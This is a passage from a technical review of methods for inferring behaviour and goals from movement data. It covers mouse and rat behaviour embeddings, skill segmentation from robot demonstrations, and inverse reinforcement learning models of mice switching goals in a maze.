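Azabou and colleagues tested BAMS on a larger competition version of the mouse data, with 5,336 clips and 13 tasks, and it ranked first overall. Its F1 score was 88.2 for strain, nearly ten points above the runner-up, and 72.0 for lighting, against 69.7 for the next best. The long-term embedding alone scored 86.5 for strain, compared with 61.3 for the short-term embedding alone. The short-term embedding did better at identifying whether mice were close together, scoring 66.6 against 62.0. The published conference version of the paper adds results on flies, where BAMS also ranked first.

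Momentary behaviour remained hard to detect. BAMS scored 1.9 for chasing, while the best competitor, which used hand-written features for pairs of mice, scored 4.6. The two main ideas in BAMS, predicting histograms and encoding two timescales separately, helped little with these behaviours. When Azabou and colleagues replaced the histograms with exact prediction, the average score for strain and lighting fell from 80.1 to 68.3, but the average for the nine momentary behaviours fell only from 19.9 to 19.5. Merging the two timescales into one encoder reduced the averages to 73.4 and 19.5. BAMS won mainly because it was better at identifying the kind of mouse and the conditions in each clip.

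### The best scores in 2026

*Elucidating the Hierarchical Nature of Behavior with Masked Autoencoders* (2024) introduced hBehaveMAE, which hides parts of the recorded body points and reconstructs them at several timescales. It matched BAMS at predicting strain and lighting and beat it at predicting momentary behaviour. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, Chen (2026) asked how much of this performance is possible without training a network.

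Chen's baseline takes each animal's body points and velocities, measured relative to the animal's own position and heading, and adds a few numbers about its nearest neighbours. It records the mean, the spread and, in some versions, a histogram of each quantity over windows from half a second to the whole clip. PCA then reduces the result to 128 numbers for the mice, the same limit as for the encoders. A second version replaces the body points with plain measurements such as speed, turning and the distance between animals. The scores below are for a linear classifier on the 13-task mouse data.

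| Method | Strain and lighting | Nine momentary behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain measurements, no training | 83.7 | 24.5 |
| Body-point summary, no training | 83.1 | 21.8 |
| hBehaveMAE | 80.3 | 22.3 |
| BAMS | 80.1 | 19.8 |
| HiDRA, an encoder for pairs of mice | 75.8 | 21.3 |

For the flies, the body-point summary averaged 52.4 over the 50 tasks, compared with 48.2 for BAMS. Summaries that use no neural network therefore have the best scores under the benchmark's linear test.

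Chen's breakdown by window length suggests why. Using only windows of eight seconds or more gave a score of 82.9 on strain and lighting, while using only windows of two seconds or less gave 71.1. Strain and lighting are constant throughout a clip, so long averages capture them well. The short windows did better on CalMS21, another dataset, labelled with bouts of attack, investigation and mounting between two mice. They scored 82.0 there, compared with 66.7 for the long windows.

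Scores on CalMS21 also depend heavily on the classifier. With a linear classifier, trained BAMS scored about 56 and a copy with random weights about 48. When Chen replaced the classifier with a small network that combines neighbouring frames, both scored between 82 and 85, and training made no measurable difference. Pretraining still improved hBehaveMAE's score by about 14 points with that network, so the BAMS result does not apply to all self-supervised training. Encoders can also score highest when labels are very scarce.

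Some recent results are hard to compare because they depend on the model used to read the embeddings. In *MICE*, Su, Li and Wu (2026) report a score of 69.3 on MABe22 for an encoder trained on six mouse datasets at once, compared with 46 for BAMS and 48 for hBehaveMAE. They read the embeddings with a small neural network, so these figures can't go in the table above. The score drops to 67.9 without the part of the encoder that relates the mice to each other, which shows that information about the other animals helps.

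### Individual rats and their progress

In *Representing Short-Term Movement to Reveal Animal Identity and Learning Progress* (October 2026), Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues applied the frozen-embedding test to rats that were learning a task. The rats ran in a Y-shaped maze with a platform at the end of each arm. Six were rewarded for visiting the platforms in a set order, and for eight others each platform had its own probability of reward. The recordings cover five days and about 45 hours. The researchers used only the nose, neck and body points, which the software tracked most reliably.

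The method, TRAIL, compresses three seconds of movement into 16 numbers. Its training is contrastive: it pulls similar examples together, as BAMS does, but also pushes others apart. The set P of positives contains segments from nearby times in the same session, and the set N of negatives contains segments from distant times or other sessions. For a segment with embedding h, the loss is

L_contrast = −(1/|P|) Σ_{h⁺ in P} log [ (e(h, h⁺) / |P|) / (ē_P + ē_N) ]

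where e(h, h′) = exp(cos(h, h′) / 0.1), and ē_P and ē_N are its averages over the positives and the negatives. The loss falls as h becomes more similar to its positives than to its negatives. A second loss, with equal weight, requires TRAIL to reconstruct the movement.

A linear classifier using TRAIL's embeddings identified the correct rat out of six 84.0% of the time. A network of the same design trained directly to identify the rats reached 78.4%. Accuracy was 63.7% with the short-term half of BAMS and 27.4% with keypoint-MoSeq's syllables. TRAIL's result is striking because its training often pushes apart two sessions of the same rat. However, the test segments came from the final 15% of each session and the training segments from the first 80% of the same sessions, so anything peculiar to a session, such as a slight shift in the tracking, could help identify the rat.

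Learning progress was harder to predict. The mean squared error for the day of recording was 1.26, compared with about 2.0 for always guessing day three, if the days contributed equal amounts of data. For proficiency, an estimate based on each rat's record of rewarded trials, the error was 0.016, compared with 0.021 for a linear model that used the raw coordinates. For success rate over one-minute intervals, the error was 0.13, only slightly better than the linear model's 0.14.

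Zhang and colleagues then separated the rat's posture from its path through the maze. Posture was better for identifying the rat (77.1% against 72.1%), and the path was better for identifying the day and the rat's proficiency. Both signals were strongest at the junction, where the rat has to choose an arm.

TRAIL was also tested on the MABe22 mice, where it scored 79.1 for strain and lighting without training on the test clips. In the TRAIL paper's own runs under that condition, BAMS scored 74.5 and hBehaveMAE 70.0. But the published figure for hBehaveMAE without the test clips is 78.5, so most of TRAIL's lead over it may come from how hBehaveMAE was run for that comparison.

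### Conditions and goals

An embedding could score 100 for strain, identity or lighting and contain no information about where a mouse was going, because all three stay the same whether the mouse is heading for food, another mouse or a quiet corner. A rat's proficiency measures how well it gets rewards, so it gives little information about the rat's goal at a given moment.

Some of BAMS's training even makes goals harder to infer. Its long-term loss pulls together the embeddings of any two moments in a one-minute clip, so that half of the embedding tends to lose whatever changes within the minute, which may include the animal's goal. The short-term half can follow faster changes, but its histogram target ignores order within each second. A mouse that darts forward and then backs away gives the same histogram of speeds as one that makes the same movements in reverse order. BAMS's input also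 omits the animal's position, so it does not directly record whether a mouse in the MABe22 arena is standing next to the grate where the mice get food and water.

The fly tasks come closest to testing for motives, since activating neurons for aggression plausibly changes what a fly is trying to do. On the 15 tasks about stimulating such neurons, Chen's body-point summary averaged 52.1, against 49.6 for random embeddings. It did no better than random embeddings on the six labelled behaviours (20.4 against 21.0). It did far better at identifying which population of flies was in the dish (57.3 against 14.5). Some of those populations have activated courtship neurons, but the classifier can use any difference between populations, including those unrelated to courtship.

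BAMS's simulated robots are a clearer case, because a designer gave each one a target speed. The long-term embedding recovered walking speed well, with a mean squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.094 for the short-term embedding. But a robot given a high target speed walks fast, so measuring its speed is enough to infer its goal. Goals are harder to infer when the same movement can serve several goals, or when the agent has not yet reached its goal.

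The rat recordings would allow that harder kind of test. Every trial runs from one platform to the next, so the destination is recorded, and a classifier could try to predict it from the first second after departure. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict five things from their embeddings, but destination was not one of them. It would be an imperfect label, since a rat may change its mind on the way, but it is much closer to a goal than the rat's name or the day of the week.

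## Cutting demonstrations into reusable skills

In robotics, researchers usually set the task themselves, so they know what the agent in a recording was trying to do. A common test bed is a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares with some walls and six objects. The agent receives a list of three objects, walks to each in turn by the shortest route and picks it up. The learning algorithm is given the states and actions but not the list, and has to divide the demonstration into pieces. Researchers can then compare the pieces with the list, which was impossible with mice in an empty box.

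The pieces cut from demonstrations are called skills. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) defines a skill as a high-level action that should be useful in many states. The simplest kind is a macroaction, a fixed sequence such as "up, up, left", which reaches a tree only if the tree is two squares up and one to the left. An option is a policy that responds to the state, together with a rule for when to stop, so it can walk to the tree from anywhere.

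### A boundary, a label and a policy

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, explain a demonstration with boundaries b_i that mark where each piece ends, a skill label z_i for each piece, and a policy π(a | s, z) for each skill. The probability of the actions, given the states, is

P(a | s) = Σ_{b, z} Π_i [ p(b_i | b_{i−1}) p(z_i) Π_{t in piece i} π(a_t | s_t, z_i) ]

The sum runs over every way of placing the boundaries and choosing the labels. All labels start out equally likely, and the length of a piece follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of about λ, which the researchers set to 3. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) contrasts CompILE, which fixes a skill's duration when the skill begins, with options, where the decision to stop or continue is made at every step.

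The sum over all possible boundaries and labels has too many terms to compute, so CompILE trains an encoder to predict them. The encoder processes the demonstration, predicts the first boundary and labels the piece before it. It then masks that piece and repeats the process on the rest. Training adjusts the encoder and the policies together so that the policies better reproduce the demonstrated actions from the states and labels. During training the boundaries are soft, meaning that each step belongs to each piece with some probability, so the algorithm can shift a boundary gradually when the reconstruction is poor.

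In the grid, CompILE reliably found where one pick-up ended and the next began, even in demonstrations with five objects after training on three. It did worse with a simulated arm that touched three coloured spheres in a set order, placing 62% of the boundaries at exactly the right step. A baseline that put boundaries at surprising actions got 25% right.

These results depend on Kipf and colleagues giving the model the number of pieces to find, which is already some information about the goals. When they allowed five pieces for the arm's three targets, accuracy fell to 30%.

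### Equally good explanations

Without such hints, training a model to reproduce actions does little to favour one segmentation over another. If skills are macroactions, for example, the sequence ABCABCABC could be nine one-action skills, three uses of the skill ABC, or a single skill that covers everything, and all three reproduce the actions perfectly. CompILE's bias towards pieces of about three steps would select ABC here, but only because someone chose the right λ. MoSeq's segmentation likewise depends on someone choosing the right stickiness setting.

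*Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) chooses the segmentation that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits. This description length has two parts, a library that spells out each skill and a message that lists which skills to use. With three possible actions, spelling out one action takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. In an efficient code, each use of a skill z takes −log₂ p(z) bits, where p(z) is that skill's share of all uses. Ignoring the few bits needed to encode the length of each list, the description lengths are as follows.

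| Segmentation | Skill uses | Message (bits) | Library (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per action | 9 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| ABC | 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One skill for the whole sequence | 1 | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

ABC gives the shortest total description because the library contains it once and the message uses it three times. In the last two rows, the message adds no length because there is only one skill to name.

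### The objective in LOVE

The method of Jiang and colleagues, LOVE, penalises only the message. It solves

minimise n × H(z), subject to L ≤ C

where n is the average number of skill uses per demonstration and H(z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z) is the average cost of naming one. L measures how badly the model explains the actions, and C is the largest value allowed. Without this limit, the cheapest solution would be one skill that explains nothing.

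In the ABC example, the penalty rules out one skill per action but leaves a tie between ABC and the whole sequence. More data may not break the tie. Suppose each demonstration has three parts, and each part is ABC or DEF with equal probability. Describing a demonstration with the skills ABC and DEF takes three uses at 1 bit each. There are eight possible demonstrations, so giving each its own skill takes one use at 3 bits, which is the same total. If some orders are more common than others, the whole-demonstration skills take fewer bits on average.

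LOVE therefore relies on limits on the number of skills and their inputs to keep a single skill from covering everything. In the grid experiments, the model had only ten skills, and each skill's policy received the current state but not the agent's list, so from a given starting position a skill could represent only one plan. With six objects on the grid, an agent can collect three of them in 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 orders, far more than ten whole-demonstration skills could reproduce. Jiang and colleagues leave accounting for the length of the library to future work, and hope that the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions will compensate for the omission.

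LOVE's penalty may not be enough for harder tasks. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained with this penalty could still treat a long trajectory as one skill. They attribute such failures to the number of possible segmentations, which is 2⁴³, or about 9 trillion, for a trajectory of 44 actions. In their method, a language model first cuts the trajectory into short segments, which the algorithm may merge but not split. In one example the language model produced 13 segments, which left 2¹² = 4,096 possible segmentations. The language model also received the task's goal in words, so this method finds skills for goals that are already known.

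### Boundaries and later learning

Jiang and colleagues first tested LOVE on sequences of coloured frames, in which each pattern was three frames of one colour. A model trained only on likelihood fit the frames about as well as LOVE did. But its F1 score for boundaries was 0.82, compared with 0.91 for LOVE, so comparing likelihoods would not have shown which segmentation was better.

The difference was much larger in the grid, where the algorithms learned from 2,000 demonstrations.

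| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| VTA with a minimum skill length | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

DDO and VTA, which maximise likelihood, put a boundary after every action, so they found nearly all the true boundaries but also many false ones. LOVE was trained with a minimum skill length of three steps, but VTA still scored low with the same minimum, so the minimum alone does not explain the result. The comparison leaves out CompILE, whose code was not available.

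The researchers then gave the skills to a new agent as extra actions and let it learn from rewards. The hardest task was to collect five objects in order, with a single reward at the end. The agent with LOVE's skills reached an average return of 0.7 out of a possible 1, while the others stayed at 0. But on three-object tasks, DDO with a minimum skill length did about as well as LOVE, although its skills ended at seemingly random places. DDO's skills moved the agent towards objects, which was enough to help it explore. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the pieces the demonstrator had in mind. How much skills speed up learning also depends on the environment. Li and colleagues proved that skills help less where solutions are harder to compress, and that adding macroactions can even make learning harder.

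### Counting the library

Several methods from 2026 also penalize the skills themselves. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a method for web agents, adds the length of every skill in the library to the length of the shortest programs that reproduce past successes. It merges skills that do the same thing and removes unused ones. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) uses this principle as a training signal on an agent's successful trajectories.

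Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. Their method, HiSD, labels video frames by appearance, with a penalty for switching labels too often. It then finds repeated runs of labels with the compression algorithm Sequitur, which replaces any repeated pair with a new symbol and deletes any symbol that it uses only once. Sequitur reduces ABCABCABC to RRR, where R stands for ABC. It would not keep a symbol for the entire sequence, because that symbol would occur only once.

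Unlike CompILE, HiSD needs no action labels. On recordings from the game Minecraft, its segments overlapped with the true ones by 38% on average, against 6% for CompILE. On the simplest task, in a two-dimensional game, CompILE did better, with 76% against 63%. HiSD builds its hierarchies by running Sequitur on the segment labels, and a single wrong label makes Sequitur treat a familiar sequence as a new one. For a task with the same steps in the same order every time, HiSD produced 36 different hierarchies instead of one.

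### Skills from a robot kitchen

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) applies its method, LOKI, to 71 successful demonstrations by a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. LOKI uses a label that identifies each demonstration as one of three tasks, but it has no labels for the four subtasks within each demonstration.

LOKI first looks for behaviour specific to one task. It learns a vector for each task and measures how clearly each step matches one of them. Moving the kettle matches clearly because it occurs in only one task, unlike opening the microwave, which occurs in all three. Changes in clarity give the first boundaries. A second network then learns to reconstruct short windows of movement, and sudden rises in its error suggest further boundaries. LOKI clusters the resulting segments and removes a boundary from this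 second step if the segments on either side fall in the same cluster. Finally, it makes all demonstrations of a task follow the same sequence of skills, so their consistency comes from the design and is not a finding.

To control the robot, LOKI learns a function that signals when a skill should end and a policy conditioned on the skill. The function was 93.7% accurate when predictions within four steps of a true boundary counted as correct. The policy's average error in predicting the next step was 6.9 with skill labels and 7.8 with skill embeddings, compared with 10.6 for the better of two earlier skill-based methods. A policy that was given only the task and no skills had an error of 2.1. Dividing behaviour into skills made it easier to interpret but harder to predict. Zhu and colleagues also mention high success rates but report no figures.

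### Behaviour graphs

Demonstrations show success, while robots at work also fail. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, combine many runs of a trained robot into one map. They take the robot policy's internal representation of each moment, average it over short windows and cluster the windows into behaviours. Each run becomes a sequence of behaviours with a start and a labelled outcome, success or failure. The arrow from behaviour u to behaviour v carries the probability

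w(u → v) = count(u → v) / Σ count(u → v′)

where the sum covers everything that ever followed u. Each behaviour also has a success rate, the share of runs containing it that succeeded. A model that reads images and text writes the captions.

In a study with three real-world tasks, 18 people examined 60 runs per task and chose which new demonstrations to collect. They reported 38% less effort with behaviour graphs than with videos, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph when they had the option. Their decisions were about equally good with either.

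The graphs can also estimate how far a run has progressed, by weighting each behaviour by its share of the time in successful runs. Across 43 datasets, the estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the true order of events, compared with 0.769 for a neural network that used the same representations. The estimates were no better than the network's at telling successful runs from failures.

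The behaviours do not match subtasks closely. When Bauer and colleagues treated the gripper's opening and closing as the true subtask boundaries and required 75% overlap, the average F1 score was 0.226. The robot's goal also does not come from the graphs, because people define what counts as success.

### When the end of a skill is a goal

A skill describes how an agent acts. An observer can infer a goal from it by assuming that the agent was trying to reach the state in which the skill ended. LOKI's stopping function makes this easy because it learns from the final state of each segment. The assumption works well for the pick-up demonstrations, where every true segment ends with the agent picking up an object from the list.

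Even there, it is unclear which feature of the end state mattered. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent used each of LOVE's skills to pick up every type of object about equally often. The skills differed mainly in direction, with one specialising in objects above the agent and another in objects up and to the right. Kipf and colleagues had also found that CompILE's skills differed by direction, although the agent's instructions named types of object. If the agent walks up and right to a tree and someone then moves the tree, an observer who relies on the skill label will predict that the agent goes up and right again. Kipf and colleagues suggest training on pairs of demonstrations that follow the same list of instructions, which could show what stays the same when the layout changes.

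Some end states are accidental. In a version of the grid task where the agent only had to visit objects, it sometimes walked over one on its way to another, and the path didn't show which visits were intended. Other end states are failures. One of Bauer and colleagues' robots had more trouble grasping a bowl on the bottom shelf than one on the top shelf. If the robot drops the bowl, the end state is a bowl on the floor, which was not the goal. LOKI avoids this problem only because all its demonstrations succeeded.

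Correctly identifying a subgoal may reveal little about the larger goal. LOKI's three kitchen tasks all begin with opening the microwave and end with opening the hinged cabinet. An observer who initially thinks the tasks equally likely still gives each a probability of one third after seeing the microwave open. If the robot then moves the kettle, the observer can identify the task, because only one includes the kettle. Compression favours skills that many trajectories share, and these are often the least useful for identifying the task. *SCAFFOLD*'s objective even penalises skills that few trajectories use.

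Finally, some goals have no end state. For example, a cook stirs a sauce to keep it from burning for as long as the heat is on. A reward function can represent this goal because it scores every step, and some methods cut trajectories where the reward function changes.

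## Mice in a labyrinth: recovering goals that change within a sequence

Four methods for finding changes in an agent's reward function were tested on the same recordings of mice in a maze, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Ten mice on restricted water moved freely through the maze for seven hours in the dark. Every path from the entrance forks six times before it ends, which makes 63 forks and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes. One dead end had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten mice, not short of water, explored the maze without a port.

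In all four models, a state is a node and an action is a choice of direction. The algorithms receive the mice's paths but not the location of the port, so if a recovered reward function is high at the port, the algorithm inferred that from the paths. However, nobody knows what a mouse wanted at a given moment, so the inferred switching times can't be checked against true ones.

### Why one reward function is not enough

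Mice pass the same fork on the way to the water and on the way home. A single reward function gives a single policy, so the probability of taking a given direction at the fork is the same on every visit. If half the visits are on the way in and half on the way out, this policy can do no better than give each direction a probability of 0.5, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per step. An observer who knew the mouse's goal on each visit would average −0.33 if the mouse went toward that goal 90% of the time.

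Rewarding both the port and the entrance does not solve the problem, because the best plan from any fork would still be the same every time. A mouse with a constant reward for being at the port would also have no reason to leave, but the real mice had to leave and return to drink again. The value of the port depends on when the mouse last drank, which cannot be determined from the node alone.

An observer can account for goals that change within a sequence by letting the reward function change or by giving it a memory, so that it can depend on earlier events as well as the current state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a single reward function with memory. The four maze models instead let the mouse change goals, although one of them also uses some memory.

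### Gradual change and sudden switches

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, proposed in 2022 that a mouse's rewards change gradually, as thirst and fatigue do. Their model, dynamic IRL, mixes a few goal maps, each of which gives every node a fixed reward:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s)

α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε_k

Here u_k is a goal map, α_{k,t} is its weight at time t, and ε_k is a small random change. For the thirsty mice, the model found a water map and a home map. The port was the most rewarding place for about the first six seconds of a trip, after which home became the most rewarding. For the other mice, the model found a home map and an "explore" map with rewards spread through the maze.

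All the trips share one set of weights, so the model describes what mice typically want six seconds after entering. Ashwood and colleagues therefore first had to select 200 similar trips. Sharing the weights also makes the gradual change hard to interpret. If half the mice turned for home after five seconds and half after seven, the shared weights would shift gradually even though each mouse changed its goal abruptly.

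*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the mouse switches goals suddenly. In its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the mouse has one goal at a time, and its next goal depends only on its current one. For example, if the mouse has a 5% chance per step of giving up on water, that chance is the same whether it has just set out or has been searching for ten minutes. MoSeq uses the same rule for syllables.

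Fitting such a model is circular because the estimated reward functions depend on which goal the mouse had at each step, and the inferred goals depend on the reward functions. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess, which can affect the result, and alternates between estimating the two. The expectation step calculates how probable each goal is at each step of the trajectory, given the current reward functions. The maximisation step re-estimates the reward functions and switching probabilities, weighting each step of the trajectory by those goal probabilities. In HIQL, the expectation step uses later steps of the trajectory as well as earlier ones, so when a mouse ends up at the port, the turns that led there count towards the water goal.

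In the same 200 trips, HIQL found two goals, which Zhu and colleagues named "thirsty" and "tired". It predicted held-out decisions better than dynamic IRL, so they concluded that goals probably change in steps. But HIQL can place a switch at a different moment on each trip, while dynamic IRL has to use the same weights on every trip. A smooth model with separate weights for each trip would be a fairer comparison. Zhu and colleagues also ran HIQL from ten initial guesses and kept the run that scored best on the test trips, which inflates its score.

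### Adding location and recent history

A mouse at the water port is more likely to change goals than a mouse in a corridor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a method called SWIRL, in which the next goal depends on the current goal and the mouse's location. The reward for each goal also depends on the last L locations (two in the main version), so the model can reward arriving at the port differently from staying there.

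Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, without selecting similar trips, whereas the earlier studies had used trips of about 20 steps. With three goals, SWIRL produced reward maps that the researchers named water, home and explore. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explore map gave a mouse at the port 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This fits the 90-second rule, since a mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by waiting briefly at the port. The map also gave 0.7 for arriving at the port from elsewhere, so the explore goal seems to include some interest in water.

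In an example trajectory not used to fit the model, the mouse's visits to the port consistently came near the end of water segments. Versions of the model without one or both kinds of history produced some water segments with no visit to the port. This is good evidence that SWIRL's water segments correspond to trips for water, although Ke and colleagues show this pattern in a plot and don't report how often it holds.

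The length of the history is limited in practice because each added location multiplies the number of combinations by 127. Two locations already give 127² = 16,129. Most of these combinations are impossible in a maze of corridors, however, and Ke and colleagues fitted versions with three and four locations. These predicted held-out behaviour better than the main version but divided the trajectories in much the same way.

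SWIRL has also been used to test whether history matters. Ke and colleagues applied it to syllables from the dopamine experiment by Markowitz and colleagues, and the versions without history in the reward predicted best. The model used five goals, and the correlation between inferred reward and dopamine ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across them. SWIRL also predicted syllables better than an AR-HMM, which has no rewards. But any table of syllable transitions can be reproduced by some reward function, so the advantage must come from how the two models were fitted.

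### PRISM step by step

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces SWIRL's fixed window with a recurrent neural network. The network updates a summary of the trajectory at every step, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance how much history matters. The model, PRISM, has K reward functions, each with its own Boltzmann policy π_k, and a gating network that gives each goal a weight.

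In the maze, the gating network turns the current node and the current action into two sets of 128 learned numbers and adds the sets together. It combines the result with its summary from the previous step to form a new summary. It then uses the new summary to calculate the weights f_{t,1}, …, f_{t,K}, which are positive and add up to 1.

The algorithm is a form of EM. It starts from an initial guess for the network and the rewards, then repeats three operations.

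1. It calculates the responsibility of each goal for each step, which is the probability that the mouse was pursuing that goal:

   w_{t,k} = f_{t,k} π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ_j f_{t,j} π_j(a_t | s_t)

2. It updates the gating network so that its weights move closer to the responsibilities, by reducing −Σ w_{t,k} log f_{t,k}. In the maze, two extra penalties discourage the weights from changing quickly between neighbouring steps.

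3. It solves for each reward function separately, counting each step in proportion to that goal's responsibility.

Suppose there are two goals, water and home, with gating weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The mouse takes a turn that has probability 0.2 under the water policy and 0.6 under the home policy. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.32, gives responsibilities of about 0.44 for water and 0.56 for home. Water had the larger gating weight, but the turn made home slightly more probable. When the algorithm solves for the rewards, this step counts as 0.44 of an observation for water and 0.56 for home.

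Unlike HIQL, PRISM does not revise earlier steps when it processes later ones. Even if the mouse soon turns back and reaches the port, the responsibilities for the earlier turn stay the same.

### Solving for the rewards

PRISM and the version of HIQL used in the maze solve for rewards with the same procedure, inverse action-value iteration. It begins with p_k(a | s), the weighted share of visits to node s on which the mice took action a. A Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1 reproduces these shares exactly if Q_k(s, a) equals log p_k(a | s) plus a constant for each node. Subtracting the value of what comes next leaves the reward:

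r_k(s, a) = log p_k(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} Q_k(s′, a′) + c_k(s)

The algorithm updates r and Q in turn until they stop changing. The constant c_k(s) can be any number, like h(s) in the syllable example, so the data alone do not determine the reward maps. The usual least-squares solution sets c_k(s) so that the rewards at each node average zero.

The formula also needs the dynamics P. In the maze they are known, because each turn leads to one particular node. In other settings researchers have to estimate them, and errors are hard to notice because the resulting policy reproduces the shares p_k whatever dynamics go into the formula. Wrong dynamics therefore distort the rewards without lowering the log-likelihood.

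As with the syllables, a high log-likelihood is little evidence for the recovered rewards, because it measures only how well K tables of action frequencies, combined by the gating network, predict what the mice do.

### The frustrated agent

Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose goals they knew. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, heading either for a target in one corner or back to its starting corner. A hidden counter records how many barriers the agent has met since it last switched goals. The first barrier gives a 15% chance of switching, and each further barrier adds 15 percentage points, up to 90%. A memoryless model such as HIQL cannot represent this rule, because the chance of switching depends on how many barriers the agent has met.

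PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood, with HIQL close behind. Sheng and colleagues also used the true rewards to measure the difference in value between the policy learned for each goal and the agent's real policy, where a smaller difference is better.

| Method | Heading for the target | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |

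By these figures, the single reward function did better than PRISM on the target, although the paper's text says PRISM did best on both goals. PRISM's advantage over HIQL on the target is also smaller than the variation between test runs, but its advantage on giving up is clearer. The experiment leaves out SWIRL, so it does not show whether using the whole history is better than using the last two locations.

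Sheng and colleagues also plot PRISM's responsibilities for one trajectory. The responsibilities switch sharply after repeated encounters with barriers, but this is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. Because they depend on the current action, they would change when the agent turned back even if the gating network had learned nothing about the counter.

### The maze scores and the current action

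In the maze, PRISM used SWIRL's 238 trajectories and three goals. The four models differ as follows.

| Model | How goals change | Recordings of thirsty mice | Goals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Weights drift smoothly | 200 similar short trips | Water, home |
| HIQL | Switches depend on the current goal | 200 similar short trips | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| SWIRL | Switches also depend on location, and rewards on the last two locations | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |
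| PRISM | A network uses the whole history | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |

PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a version of PRISM with one goal. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, PRISM typically assigned a probability of 0.52 to the turn the mouse actually made, compared with 0.48 for SWIRL and 0.42 for the one-goal version.

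These scores may not be comparable, because PRISM's gating network receives the current action. This is reasonable for explaining a completed trajectory, but a prediction of an action cannot use the action itself. The natural score is the average of log Σ_k f_{t,k} π_k(a_t | s_t), and if f_{t,k} depends on a_t, the sum is no longer a probability.

Suppose the mouse at the same fork can only go left or right. The water policy gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2, and the home policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A gating network that received the action could put all its weight on water whenever the mouse went left and on home whenever it went right. The model would then give left a score of 0.8 and right a score of 0.6, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1. With enough goals, it could give almost every action a score near 1 by using the action itself to choose the goal.

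Training pushes the network in this direction. In the worked example, the responsibility for home was 0.56. If the network matched this exactly and the policies stayed the same, the responsibility would rise to 0.79 in the next round and 0.92 in the one after. Without access to the action, the network could not do this, because it would have to give the same weights before a left turn and a right turn.

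Sheng and colleagues do not say how they calculated the held-out score, so it is unclear whether the network received the current action then too. SWIRL's score does not have this problem, because Ke and colleagues calculate it by predicting each goal from earlier steps. If PRISM's network did receive the action, the gap between −0.65 and −0.73 is not evidence that PRISM predicts mice better. If it did not, PRISM does predict better than the version of SWIRL with two locations, but Sheng and colleagues did not compare it with the versions that use three or four, which Ke and colleagues had found to predict better than the two-location version.

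One of PRISM's results suggests that access to the action does not guarantee a high score. When a transformer replaced the recurrent neural network, PRISM scored −0.87 with three goals, the same as with one. The transformer received the same inputs, and the paper does not mention hiding later steps from it. But this score conflicts with the paper's statement that all three types of network improved steadily as goals were added, so it may come from a failed training run. Replacing the current action with the previous one and scoring PRISM again would settle the question.

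The recovered policies are easier to check. The most probable turns lead from the entrance to the port under the water goal and back to the entrance under the home goal. Under exploration, they have no common destination. The boundaries between segments line up with visits to the port and the entrance. They are smooth partly because of the penalties on rapid change, whose strength Sheng and colleagues chose.

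### Four phases of robot movement

Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations in which people remotely controlled a robot arm. They used an existing image network to turn each camera frame into a vector. They then clustered the frames into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions, from which they could estimate the dynamics.

With four goals, PRISM divided the demonstrations into phases that the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. The phases looked consistent across different objects and settings, but there were no labelled boundaries to score them against. The log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off. Sheng and colleagues chose four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

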